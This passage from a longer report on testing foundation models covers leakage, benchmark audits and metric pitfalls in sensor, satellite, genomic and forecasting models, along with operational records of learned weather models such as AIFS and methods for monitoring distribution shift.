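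An agency copying this design should fix three weaknesses. All three models received the verdict "partial replication", even though UCE scored well below the baseline on K562. A better rule would have separate verdicts for beating random numbers and beating the baseline. Shoeibi and Yousefi saved individual predictions only for Geneformer, so they could not calculate confidence intervals for the other two models without reopening the test. They also registered the plan for Geneformer alone, then applied the same rules to scGPT and UCE.

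The labels came from the same measurements of gene activity as the inputs, which gave the baseline an advantage. Four simple summaries of the size of the change already explained 73% of the variation in RPE1 and 58% in K562. A task based on an independent measurement, such as whether the cell survives, might have left more room for a foundation model to help.

### Sensors, devices and the people who wear them

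Many pretrained sensor models accept only a fixed number of channels and one sampling rate, but a new wristband or heart monitor can change both. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (Chen, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIP, a model that handles such changes without retraining. SLIP cuts each recording into patches and adjusts their length to the input. For example, 16 readings at 100 per second and 80 readings at 500 per second both cover 0.16 seconds. A model that can treat each set as one patch avoids the error in the earlier wristband example.

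The team tested SLIP on 11 data sets that were not in its pretraining data, training a linear probe on the frozen encoder for each. They compared it with other pretrained models and with PatchTST, a network of 0.9 million weights trained from scratch on each task. SLIP's encoder has 120 million. The accuracies, in percent, include:

| Task | PatchTST, from scratch | SLIP | Best other pretrained model |
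|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition, two data sets | 85.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 (SensorLM) |
| Sleep stages | 84.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 (NormWear) |
| Heart conditions | 75.9 | 70.8 | 72.9 (MOMENT) |
| Stress, two data sets | 62.2 | 68.6 | 64.1 (SensorLM) |
| All 11 data sets | 76.2 | 77.1 | 73.6 (SensorLM) |

SLIP was the best pretrained model on average, but it led PatchTST, the small network, by less than one point. On heart conditions, PatchTST beat every pretrained model. The comparison slightly disadvantages SLIP, because training updated all of PatchTST's weights but left SLIP's encoder frozen. Even so, a hospital with enough labelled recordings should try the small network first.

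Accuracy can be misleading, as another result shows. On a stroke task, SLIP scored 91.67%, and five other models, including PatchTST, all scored exactly 90.91%. Those five probably labelled every recording "no stroke". The published percentages fit a test set of 132 recordings, in which case SLIP classified just one more recording correctly than the other five models.

A good forecast is also weak evidence that a model can classify. Chen, Pillai and colleagues report that Chronos-2 reproduced motion signals with low error, but its embeddings did not separate walking upstairs from walking downstairs.

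Each probe in these tests was trained and tested on the same data set. The results therefore show that SLIP's embeddings are useful on unfamiliar data when the developer has labels from the new source, but not how well a probe would work if a hospital trained it on one device and then used it on another.

A change in the people being measured can matter as much as a change in the device. In *LENS*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe symptoms of depression and anxiety from phone and watch data. Their 50,957 samples came from 258 people in the United States, all diagnosed with major depression and wearing the same model of Garmin watch. That is about 198 samples per person. If the correlation between errors for the same person were 0.5, the samples would be equivalent to about 510 independent ones under the formula for clustered tests given earlier.

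The stated intended use of LENS is suitably narrow. It would give clinicians a summary before they see a patient already in care, and its developers do not propose it for screening the public. A health service would need new evidence to use it for screening, since most people it screened would have no diagnosis. A clinic whose patients wore a different watch would also need new evidence.

To separate the effects of device and population, a tester can have the same people wear both devices at once, much as the Stockholm team put the same slides through five scanners. Suppose a model recognises activities with 90% accuracy on the old device and 84% on the new one in the same people, and with 81% accuracy when a new group wears the old device. If the two losses added up, accuracy would be 75% when the new group wears the new device. If the tester measures 70% instead, the combination lowers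 accuracy by a further 5 points, which neither separate test would have revealed. The same design works for body position, with one device on the wrist and another on the ankle.

If the new device causes most of the loss, converting its units and sampling rate may recover some of it, and the paired recordings make this easy to check. If the loss comes from the new group, the developer probably needs labelled data from that group.

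Factories can fit two sensors to the same machine, but they also need to test on machines that supplied no training data. Faults are rare, so the number of faulty machines limits how precisely a test can estimate the share of faults a model misses. If a model detects the fault in all 10 faulty machines in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Adding a million readings from healthy machines would not lower that limit.

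## Audits of benchmarks and published scores

Few agencies have the resources to test every candidate model on data from their own floods, patients or machines, so most will start from published scores. Those scores help only if different papers ran comparable tests and the models were not trained on the test data. Several teams have checked whether these conditions hold, and their results give buyers reason to be cautious.

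### 152 papers on satellite models

Corley and colleagues collected 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models pretrained on satellite or aerial data. They started from two surveys, followed citations to newer work, searched for papers that predate the term "foundation model" and added 26 papers from expert suggestions and new releases. Two language models extracted each paper's benchmarks, scores, pretraining data and released files, and a team member checked the entries where separate passes disagreed. In a further check of 37 papers, five people agreed with 89.3% of the extracted entries but with each other only 85.4% of the time, which suggests that some papers are unclear.

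The 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks in 1,046 evaluations, an average of about 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of the evaluations, and more than a third of the papers used none of the ten most common. The number of single-use benchmarks rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

With so many benchmarks, a developer can easily find some that make a model look better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Roque and colleagues in which someone could have made 46% of the forecasting models look like the best available by picking just four data sets.

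To see whether papers agree when they run the same test, Corley's team grouped 11,488 scores by model, benchmark, metric, adaptation method and training conditions. Of these combinations, 252 had scores from at least two papers. The highest and lowest scores differed by 5 points or more for 47 of the 252, by 10 or more for 18, and by over 20 for 6. Repeating a run with a new random seed typically changes a score by about 1 point.

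The median difference was only 0.1 points, so most published scores agree closely. Some of this agreement may come from papers that copied a competitor's score from an earlier paper without saying so. A copied score matches the original even if the original was wrong, and nobody knows how many of the 252 cases involve copies.

A large difference between published scores does not prove a mistake either. One paper gives the satellite model CROMA a score of 30.1 on a map of cashew plantations, and another gives it 62.2. Corley and colleagues could not tell whether the two teams had used the same decoder, the part that turns embeddings into a map. In the adaptation experiments described earlier, Clay scored more than twice as high on cashew plantations with full fine-tuning as with a probe. An unreported difference in method could easily explain the gap between the CROMA scores, but a buyer still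 doesn't know which score to expect.

Scores from the same data and task are not always comparable. Greco and Rawlik (2025), in *Same model, better performance*, tested three models on BEND, a benchmark for DNA models, and varied only the number of processes loading the data and the size of the buffer used to shuffle examples. People usually choose these settings to suit their computer, but changing them shifted the scores of identical models by up to 4% and altered the ranking of the three models.

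An outsider often can't settle such questions by rerunning the model. In the satellite audit, 39% of the papers had released no weights, including 19% that had released code. It is also hard to tell why one model beats another, because 94 of the 126 papers that name their pretraining data used a combination that no other paper used. A better score could come from the data, the network or the training method.

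Corley and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Release the weights of any model meant for reuse under a named licence, or explain what prevents it.
2. Test on a shared core of benchmarks that suits the model's sensors and tasks, and add others as needed.
3. Mark every competitor's score as copied or rerun, with its source or settings.
4. Report how much the main results vary over at least three complete runs, or state that they come from a single run.
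5. Build one evaluation program, maintained by a third party, for every developer to use.
6. When a new model changes more than one of the pretraining data, the network and the training method, include an experiment that isolates the change behind the claimed improvement.

The geo-eval-harness described earlier, from a team that overlaps with this one, addresses the fifth recommendation. The second recommendation is more contentious, because developers may tune their models to a fixed set of benchmarks. Corley's team proposes reducing that risk by updating the set and holding out new regions and periods. They also warn that existing benchmarks tend to cover places where labels were easy to collect, so even a reproducible score may be a poor guide to how well a model performs where an agency works.

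### Neighbouring images

A score can also be reproducible but too high. This happens with leakage, when the test data, or closely related data, were available during training.

In satellite images, leakage usually comes from neighbouring tiles, which often show the same field in the same weather from the same satellite pass. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) explains that randomly splitting tiles between training and test sets leaves many test tiles with a near-duplicate in the training set. The model can then score well by memorising places.

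*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) uses a data set of 1,224 labelled images but only 408 separate scenes, because each scene comes with two mirror images. If a random fifth of the images went into the test set, about 96% of the test images would have at least one other version of the same scene in the training set. The researchers therefore kept all three versions of each scene in the same set.

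Keeping copies together did not remove the similarity between neighbouring tiles. The researchers compared the land-cover mix of pairs of tiles and found an average difference of 0.55 for consecutive tiles and 1.06 for random pairs. They therefore held out runs of consecutive tiles and discarded two training tiles at each boundary. This controls only for neighbours along the direction in which the tiles were exported, so they expect some leakage to remain. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out a similar gap in two published methods for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands. Both prevent training and test patches from overlapping, but a test pixel can still lie next to a training pixel.

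Measuring how much leakage raises a score is difficult because separating the training and test areas usually changes something else too. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025) reports one attempt, using Sentinel images and a conventional model. The researchers divided the forest into square blocks and assigned each whole block to either training or validation. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.82 with blocks 60 metres wide and 0.63 with blocks 200 metres wide.

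The researchers attribute the drop to larger blocks leaving less training data, and they chose the 60-metre blocks for their study. But leakage between neighbouring plots would produce the same pattern. They could have separated the two explanations by training on equally large samples at every block size. Without that test, the share of the 0.19 drop due to leakage is unknown. Prithvi's lower score on the Bolivian flood is similarly hard to interpret, since part of that drop must come from Bolivia itself.

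How far test data should be from training data depends on how the map will be used. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* cites earlier work in which testing on separate blocks greatly underestimated a map's accuracy. If an agency has labels scattered across a district and wants to fill in the rest, most of the places it maps will be near a label, so its test locations should be similarly close to training labels. If it wants to map a district without any labels, it should hold out whole districts for testing.

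### Related DNA sequences

*LOCO-EPI* (Tahir, Khan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of leakage in genomics. The task is to predict whether an enhancer, a piece of DNA that raises a gene's activity, interacts with a particular promoter. Developers had reported AUCs as high as 0.99 on a public set of about 218,000 pairs. They usually split the set at random, so pairs from the same stretch of the genome landed in both the training and test sets.

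Tahir's team trained a small convolutional network on random splits and got AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for six types of human cell. They then trained the same network 23 times for each cell type, each time holding out one chromosome for testing. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. Having less training data cannot explain much of the drop, because every round still used at least 86% of the pairs. The network had apparently learned little beyond how to recognise regions of the genome.

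The team also built a network that both reads the sequence and counts short DNA fragments. This raised the median AUC on held-out chromosomes by 7 to 10 points, a useful gain that still left it far below 0.99. The networks were not foundation models, and other tasks may have much less data leakage. Still, a laboratory that sees an AUC above 0.9 for a DNA model should first find out how the developers split the data.

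Holding out whole chromosomes for testing doesn't remove all leakage, because duplication during evolution has left many closely related sequences on different chromosomes. *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* reports that the performance of models predicting gene activity varied with how similar the test sequences were to the training sequences. A model that has memorised one sequence can often predict the activity of a close relative without having learned anything about gene regulation. The preprint introduces hashFrag, a tool that keeps related sequences on the same side of the split between training and test data.

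*mRNABench* (Shi, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to foundation models for messenger RNA, the copies of genes from which cells make proteins. If gene A is related to gene B and gene B to gene C, its strictest split puts all three in the same set, even if A and C look different. This can keep large gene families entirely out of the training set, leaving the model with less variety to learn from.

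These methods control only the labelled data. A model pretrained on the whole human genome has already processed every human test sequence, though without their labels. To rule out this exposure, a tester would need sequences from a species or a laboratory design that the developer did not use.

### Sensors that recorded the same weather

Forecasting models are especially prone to leakage because they train on past recordings, and testers usually score them on past recordings too. Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included a test series, from indirect leakage, where it included other series recording the same events.

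An audit of the data behind 22 time-series foundation models found 401 data sets. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Some developers pretrained their models on a collection of Australian electricity records, while others used it to test how their models handled unfamiliar data.

Names are little help in finding overlaps between collections. The same electricity data set is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Data sets that look alike can also differ: two collections contain New York car rides from 2015, apparently from the same source, but one has Uber's rides and the other has Lyft's. A tester has to compare the numbers themselves, and even those may have been rescaled or resampled.

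Indirect leakage is even harder to rule out. Suppose a power company tests a model on its electricity demand for 2023, and the model's training data include a neighbouring company's demand for the same year. The model may have learned from those data when the 2023 heatwaves came, but in service it will have to forecast heatwaves that have not yet happened.

In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, Rodrigo and Ortiz measured this effect with public transport in Madrid. They trained two models on bus, road and train traffic and tested each on forecasting metro traffic, which was in neither training set. One model's training data stopped before the test period, while the other's continued to the end of it. The average error was 439 for the first and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43%. The second model also had more training data, which may account for some of the improvement.

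Madrid was close to a worst case, because almost all of the training series were strongly related to the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore also tested a case with fewer related series. They trained small networks on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and used them to forecast the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. When the seven indices ran through 2020 instead of stopping in December 2019, the average error up to 1 May fell from about 217 to 190, and the forecasts were better in eight of ten runs. After that date the errors were almost equal, so the extra data seem to have helped specifically with the crash.

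Neither experiment used a released foundation model. Meyer's team expect larger models to be more susceptible, but acknowledge that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

### How much a familiar rain gauge helps

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured direct leakage in Chronos, a released model. They chose Chronos because its developers have published its training files. These include daily rainfall from some American gauges but apparently not from others in the same national network.

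The team took records of 576 days. The model reads the first 512 days and forecasts the last 64. They compared three groups:

| Group | Period | Records | In the training files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen gauges | 2010–2014 | 299 | Yes, checked day by day |
| Unseen neighbours | 2010–2014 | 300 | No, according to the list of data sets |
| Recent records | From June 2024 | 1,055 | No, because they are newer than the model |

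To verify the first group, the team converted the units and compared every value with the training files. Of 300 records, 299 matched exactly. The team dropped the other record because the training file lacked one of its days. The typical unseen gauge was 39 kilometres from the nearest gauge in the training data, so it had often recorded the same storms.

The team compared the seen gauges with their unseen neighbours rather than with the recent records, although only the recent records were certain to be new. Simple statistics of the rainfall could distinguish the recent records from the older ones without any model, and one version of Chronos forecast them more accurately than older records from the same set of gauges. Comparing them with the seen gauges would therefore mostly have measured how rainfall differed between the two periods.

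The measure was log loss, summed over the whole forecast. For the version of Chronos with 46 million weights, the loss averaged 134.65 on the unseen gauges and was 5.03 higher on the seen ones, so the model did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.65 lower to 16.05 higher. At the lower end, which is the largest leakage effect within the interval, having seen a gauge would have reduced the loss by 5.65/134.65, or 4.2%.

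That calculation assumes both groups are equally hard to forecast, but rain at the seen gauges was harder to forecast. After correcting for this with a measure computed from the rainfall alone, the team got limits of 4.8% to 5.2% for four sizes of Chronos. Nearby gauges, like neighbouring satellite tiles, count as fewer independent cases, and treating them as a group raised the limits to between 5.2% and 5.7%.

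As a separate check, the study tested five models from other families whose published training data do not list these gauges. They also did worse on the seen group. With these models as controls, the upper limit on the advantage was 5.8%. A 4.8% advantage would mean that the model gave about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred. The study was likely to detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The limit is lower than that because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

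### Planting copies on purpose

Yang and colleagues then investigated how many times a model must be trained on a record before it forecasts that record noticeably better. They continued training six models on 8,000 ordinary rainfall records plus planted copies of others. The copies were exact, nearly identical, or blended with another record, and each appeared 10 to 320 times during training. To test for memorisation, the team compared how much the models improved on the originals with how much they improved on 400 records they had never seen.

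| Model | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, 46 million weights | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Chronos, 709 million weights | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Not detected | 10, but not at higher numbers |
| Moirai, small version | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

The numbers are the fewest exposures at which either of two statistical tests found an effect. When the team checked two of the models after every pass through the data, they detected exact copies after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and 9 in TimesFM 1.0. So exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in five of the six models.

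This helps explain the small effect for the rain gauges. The team estimate that Chronos saw each day of a gauge's record about 1.2 times in unmixed form during pretraining, and that it had about a 1 in 551 chance of seeing one particular 576-day record whole. The planted copies also made up 19% of the new training data and came at the end of training, so no later training could overwrite them. Memorising a record in ordinary pretraining probably takes more exposures than in this experiment, though nobody has tested that.

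The 5% limit leaves out indirect leakage, so it does not conflict with the Madrid result. The unseen gauges had a typical correlation of 0.63 with nearby records in the training data, which means that data already contained much of their weather, recorded by other instruments. Both groups shared that advantage, so it cancels out of the comparison. Anything the model learned about American weather in general also cancels out, though that arguably shouldn't count as leakage.

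The limit does not apply to other models or other kinds of data. TimesFM picked up near-copies and blends as well as exact copies, so indirect leakage is a bigger worry for that model. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which developers retrained Moirai without the training portions of a benchmark's data sets. The original version scored better than the retrained one on most of the affected data sets. The comparison is also observational, because the gauges did not enter the training data at random, and the only evidence that the neighbouring gauges were absent is a list of data sets.

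### A score that ignored the model

Log loss was not the team's first choice of metric. Chronos's developers usually report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average day-to-day change in the past record}}$$

About 73% of the days in the rainfall data were dry. MASE scores the median forecast, the value that, according to the model, is equally likely to be too high or too low. A model that gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and one that gives a 1% chance both have a median forecast of zero, so MASE scores them the same, even though the difference would matter to a farmer.

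Yang and colleagues calculated that forecasting no rain on any day would give a MASE of 0.6398, the same score as the Chronos model with 46 million weights. The smallest Chronos model scored exactly the same as each larger one on at least 97% of the records. The scores in a published table would have depended almost entirely on how dry the gauges were, and hardly at all on the models.

Nobody could tell from MASE whether Chronos had learned anything about rain, since the model's probabilities may have been useful even when its median forecast was zero. Accuracy was similarly uninformative for the flood maps and the stroke task described earlier.

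A tester can check with little effort whether a metric separates good models from poor ones by scoring a trivial answer, such as "no rain" or "no flood", and a deliberately weak model alongside the model under test. If all three score about the same, the test needs another metric. For rainfall, that might be the share of very wet days for which the model gave at least a 50% chance of heavy rain, together with the number of false alarms.

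### Looking for fresh data

Meyer and colleagues propose two rules for fair tests of forecasting models. First, developers should be free to train on anything, so testers have to find data that no model could have seen. Second, every test observation should be from after the training data of all the compared models ends. The second rule also prevents indirect leakage, because no training series can include data from the test period.

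The rain-gauge study is consistent with these rules, even though its recent records were a poor comparison group. Recent data are suitable for ranking models, since all are tested on the same weather, but not for calculating how much leakage raised an old score, because the weather has changed as well.

TIME, a forecasting benchmark by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), has 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never used. They come from government portals, companies, universities, open archives and forecasting competitions. Software repairs the timestamps and flags series that barely change, consist of random noise or duplicate one another, and people then decide what to keep. People also choose how far ahead the models must forecast, based on what a user of the data would need. The benchmark has 98 tasks in total.

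For each task, Qiao and colleagues divide a model's error by that of a seasonal rule, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. A result of 0.7 means the model's error is 30% lower than the rule's. Of 12 foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex did best, and newer versions consistently beat older ones from the same family. The team take this as evidence of real progress. That is plausible, but newer models also tend to have larger and more recent training data, which could include more of the test period.

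Data that no earlier benchmark has used can still overlap with a model's pretraining data. The developer may have downloaded the same government records, or records of the same weather from another source. TIME does not require its test periods to be later than every model's training data, so it protects better against direct leakage than against indirect leakage.

It has not solved the problem of uninformative metrics either. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that misses the sharp spikes in the series despite a good MASE of 0.662. They found that models often produce nearly flat forecasts for very variable series and still score well, so they publish plots for users to inspect. Rankings also changed when the team averaged over individual variables instead of tasks. An agency that needs to predict spikes in demand should look at those plots before the ranking.

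Other benchmarks restrict the data in different ways. According to Meyer and colleagues, GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection separate from its test set, which helps only if developers train only on that collection. TempusBench uses 48 tasks from sources absent from any known training collection and proposes adding live tests. The M6 forecasting competition had already used live testing, asking entrants to predict future financial prices. Live tests are slow because forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, but no one can leak the answers beforehand.

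Once a benchmark's data are published, it becomes less reliable as a test on unseen data, because the next developer can train on them. A flood agency can avoid this by privately labelling a few floods that happened after the supplier finished training the model, and not releasing the labels. It can reuse the labels to test the next supplier's model if that model's training data also end before the floods.

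## Models in service and how they are monitored

An agency can use a private test on recent floods to measure how well a model works when it enters service. After that, satellites, software, procedures and the habits of the people who use the maps all change. The best public records of how models perform in service come from weather centres, which have run learned models operationally since 2025 and routinely score them alongside their existing physical models.

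### What a test set leaves out

A model in service depends on other systems, and an improvement in one of them can make the model's output worse. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its physical model, the IFS. AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of the current weather. Before upgrading the IFS in May 2026, ECMWF fed data from the new version into the ensemble version of AIFS and found that its forecasts got worse. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a new AIFS on data that included output from the upgraded IFS, and replaced both models on the same day. It now considers it "highly probable" that each major IFS upgrade will require a new AIFS.

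An input's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. The same upgrade moved part of the rain and snow, normally 40%, from the IFS's "convective" category to "large-scale". ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* explains that this disrupted ecPoint, a program that estimates rainfall at single points from forecasts for whole grid squares. The convective share of the rain was a key input, and high values had become much rarer, so ECMWF had to rebuild the program's decision rules.

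Test sets usually don't account for deadlines, so an accurate forecast that arrives late would still get full marks. The US National Hurricane Center releases its official forecast three hours after the nominal start of each cycle, about an hour before the main American physical model finishes its run. Forecasters therefore use that model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest position. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues note in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) that output from some AI models did not reliably arrive on time in 2025.

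Weather centres have an advantage because they can soon compare a forecast with the weather that followed. Even so, the US National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against storm tracks that its experts finalise after each storm. A hospital may wait months for a biopsy to confirm whether a model was right, and many patients never have one. If only the patients that the model flags get a biopsy, the hospital will learn about the model's false alarms but not about the cancers it missed.

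Users also adapt to a model. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, so the official forecast is no longer an independent comparison for those models. If forecasters follow a model closely, their forecasts will agree with it more often, whether or not it is right.

### How weather models compare with other foundation models

AIFS and its American counterpart were built in much the same way as an adapted foundation model. ECMWF pretrained the ensemble version of AIFS for 300,000 steps on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It then fine-tuned the model for 7,900 steps on more recent data from its operational system. The US weather agency, NOAA, fine-tuned Google DeepMind's GraphCast model on its own data. NOAA also trained GraphCast from scratch on those data, and both versions predicted Atlantic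 hurricane tracks better than NOAA's physical model.

The main difference is that a weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere both in pretraining and in service, whereas Prithvi cannot map a flood until someone adapts it. Weather models also get their inputs in a fixed format from a single supplier, often the same organisation that runs them. Their record is therefore probably close to a best case for a foundation model in service. A flood agency can copy the weather centres' procedures, but it shouldn't expect similar reliability.

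### The European record

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and the ensemble version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, in July. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that, for past periods such as 2023, AIFS had a lead of 12 to 24 hours over older versions of the IFS in forecasts for several days ahead. A 24-hour lead means that a five-day AIFS forecast is as accurate as a four-day forecast from those older versions.

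The advantage has continued in service. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables, even though an upgrade had just given the IFS its largest improvement in over a decade. AIFS was also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tended to underestimate their strength.

ECMWF publishes scorecards for both systems, along with a list of known faults that is at least as useful for deciding whether to rely on a forecast. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the model's weak forecasts of extremes partly to its training objective, which penalised squared error and so favoured smooth forecasts. If a storm will hit one of two towns and the model cannot predict which, forecasting moderate wind in both gives a lower squared error than forecasting a gale in the wrong one.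 AIFS also has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS, so it cannot represent the small area of strongest wind near a cyclone's centre.

ECMWF's model kept forecasting rain in the same few places, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, under clear skies and high pressure. The excess was often 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. ECMWF traced it to an excessive weight on soil moisture in training, cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The false rain disappeared, while overall skill and bias stayed about the same. Average scores were therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but the spots were visible on a map of accumulated rain.

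ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the ensemble version can produce unphysical patterns over high ground after about ten days. The forecasts in an ensemble should differ from each other by about as much as their average differs from the actual weather, but in this ensemble they differ by more. The model is therefore underconfident on average, unlike the satellite encoders, which are overconfident under cloud.

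Weather centres cannot always say what the right answer was. In one comparison, AIFS classed 47% of global rain as convective and the IFS classed 56%, and ECMWF comments that "it is hard to verify what is the truth". ERA5 is a common reference for scoring forecasts, but it is also the main training data for many learned models, which could give them an unfair advantage. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore repeats part of its comparison using ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather as the reference. Like ERA5, those estimates come partly from a physical model, so neither reference is neutral.

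### The American record

The NHC measures a forecast's skill against a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here e_f is the average error of the forecast, and e_b is the average error of a rule that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. If the rule's position error averages 200 nautical miles and the forecast's averages 60, the skill is 70%. Negative skill means the forecast did worse than the rule. When the NHC compares models, it uses only the cases for which all of them made a forecast, so a model's results don't look better because it made no forecast for a difficult storm.

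In the 2025 Atlantic season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecast for 12 to 72 hours ahead. The center issued 240 forecasts that season for only 13 storms. If errors within a storm had a correlation of 0.5, the 240 forecasts would count as about 25 independent ones, too few to establish a slight lead. The next season provides stronger evidence. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September the model's errors were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days, across the Atlantic and two Pacific regions.

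The same article shows that a model with low average error can still give inconsistent forecasts. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who calculated the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager cannot start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so a sensible acceptance criterion would limit how much successive forecasts may change.

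Results for storm strength varied much more between models. DeepMind's model, developed with the NHC specifically for hurricanes, gave the best intensity forecasts of 2025 at most time ranges, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). AIFS, also a learned model but built for general weather, had negative skill, so only DeepMind's model was fit for predicting hurricane strength that year.

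NOAA launched its own learned model, AIGFS, in December 2025, and has made conflicting statements about how well it forecasts hurricane intensity. NOAA said in its launch announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, that intensity forecasts were worse than before. In its *Change Log*, NOAA says that two changes to the training had made them comparable to those of the physical model, the GFS. Routine public scoring could help resolve the conflict, but it began only on 16 June 2026, six months after launch. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* that AIGFS predicted large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than the GFS and had a smaller temperature bias over the United States, but their summary does not cover hurricanes.

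NOAA also combines learned and physical forecasts. Its hybrid ensemble has 31 members of each kind, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combined ensemble consistently beats either group alone. This makes sense if the two kinds of model make different errors, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says they do. An agency with a working method may therefore do better to run it alongside a learned one than to replace it.

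### Medical devices and satellite models

Medical imaging has no comparable public record. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to clear devices built on foundation models. In 2025, for example, it cleared Aidoc software that flags rib fractures on CT scans. No one seems to have published how accurate any of these devices has been since release, so a hospital considering one has to rely on tests done before clearance and on its own monitoring.

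There also seems to be no public record of anyone regularly comparing the operational output of the satellite models Prithvi, OlmoEarth, AlphaEarth or Tessera with later measurements. The test of Prithvi on 19 new floods comes closest, but it was a single study of past events. AlphaEarth and Tessera are harder to monitor because many users download ready-made embeddings. Those users can't check the images that went into the model, so they depend on the supplier to notice a faulty sensor.

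Agencies using these models will have to do most of the monitoring themselves. They can use four methods, each of which misses problems that another can catch.

### Input checks

The cheapest way to monitor a model is to check the data before the model runs. When the agency accepts a model, it records the expected band order, units, resolution and processing version, and the usual distribution of values in each band. A program compares every new image with this record. It rejects images in the wrong format and raises an alarm if, for example, the average brightness of a band moves outside its usual range for the season.

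These checks catch many of the errors described earlier, such as swapped units, and they work on the first bad image. Checking only names and units would have missed the change in ECMWF's convective rain, but checking the distribution would probably have caught it. No input check can detect that users now want permanent lakes left off the map, because the images have not changed.

The agency can check outputs in a similar way. ECMWF found that AIFS occasionally predicts rain without cloud, which a simple rule could flag. For flood maps, a rule might flag water on steep slopes.

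### Two-sample tests on embeddings

An image can pass every check on its format and brightness and still show something unfamiliar, such as a type of farmland absent from the training data. A two-sample test looks for such changes by comparing a batch of new embeddings with a reference set from the period when the agency accepted the model. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For reference embeddings x₁ to x_n and new embeddings y₁ to y_m, its square is estimated by

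$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The function k measures similarity. A usual choice is

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ setting what counts as distant. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the averages are 0.60 within the reference set, 0.70 within the new batch and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. If both groups came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero.

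To decide whether 0.20 is large, the program pools the embeddings, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this 1,000 times and raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits. Tiles from the same satellite scene resemble each other, so the program should keep them together when it splits the data. Otherwise it will raise false alarms whenever a batch contains a few unusual scenes.

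Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried MMD and seven other batch tests on aerial photographs. They trained a small network on one data set and applied it to another with equivalent classes, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The tests generally detected the change more often with batches of 64 images than with 16, though some did well with 16. The published detection rates count only batches from the new data set, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. An agency should therefore also run its chosen test on ordinary batches to see how often it raises false alarms.

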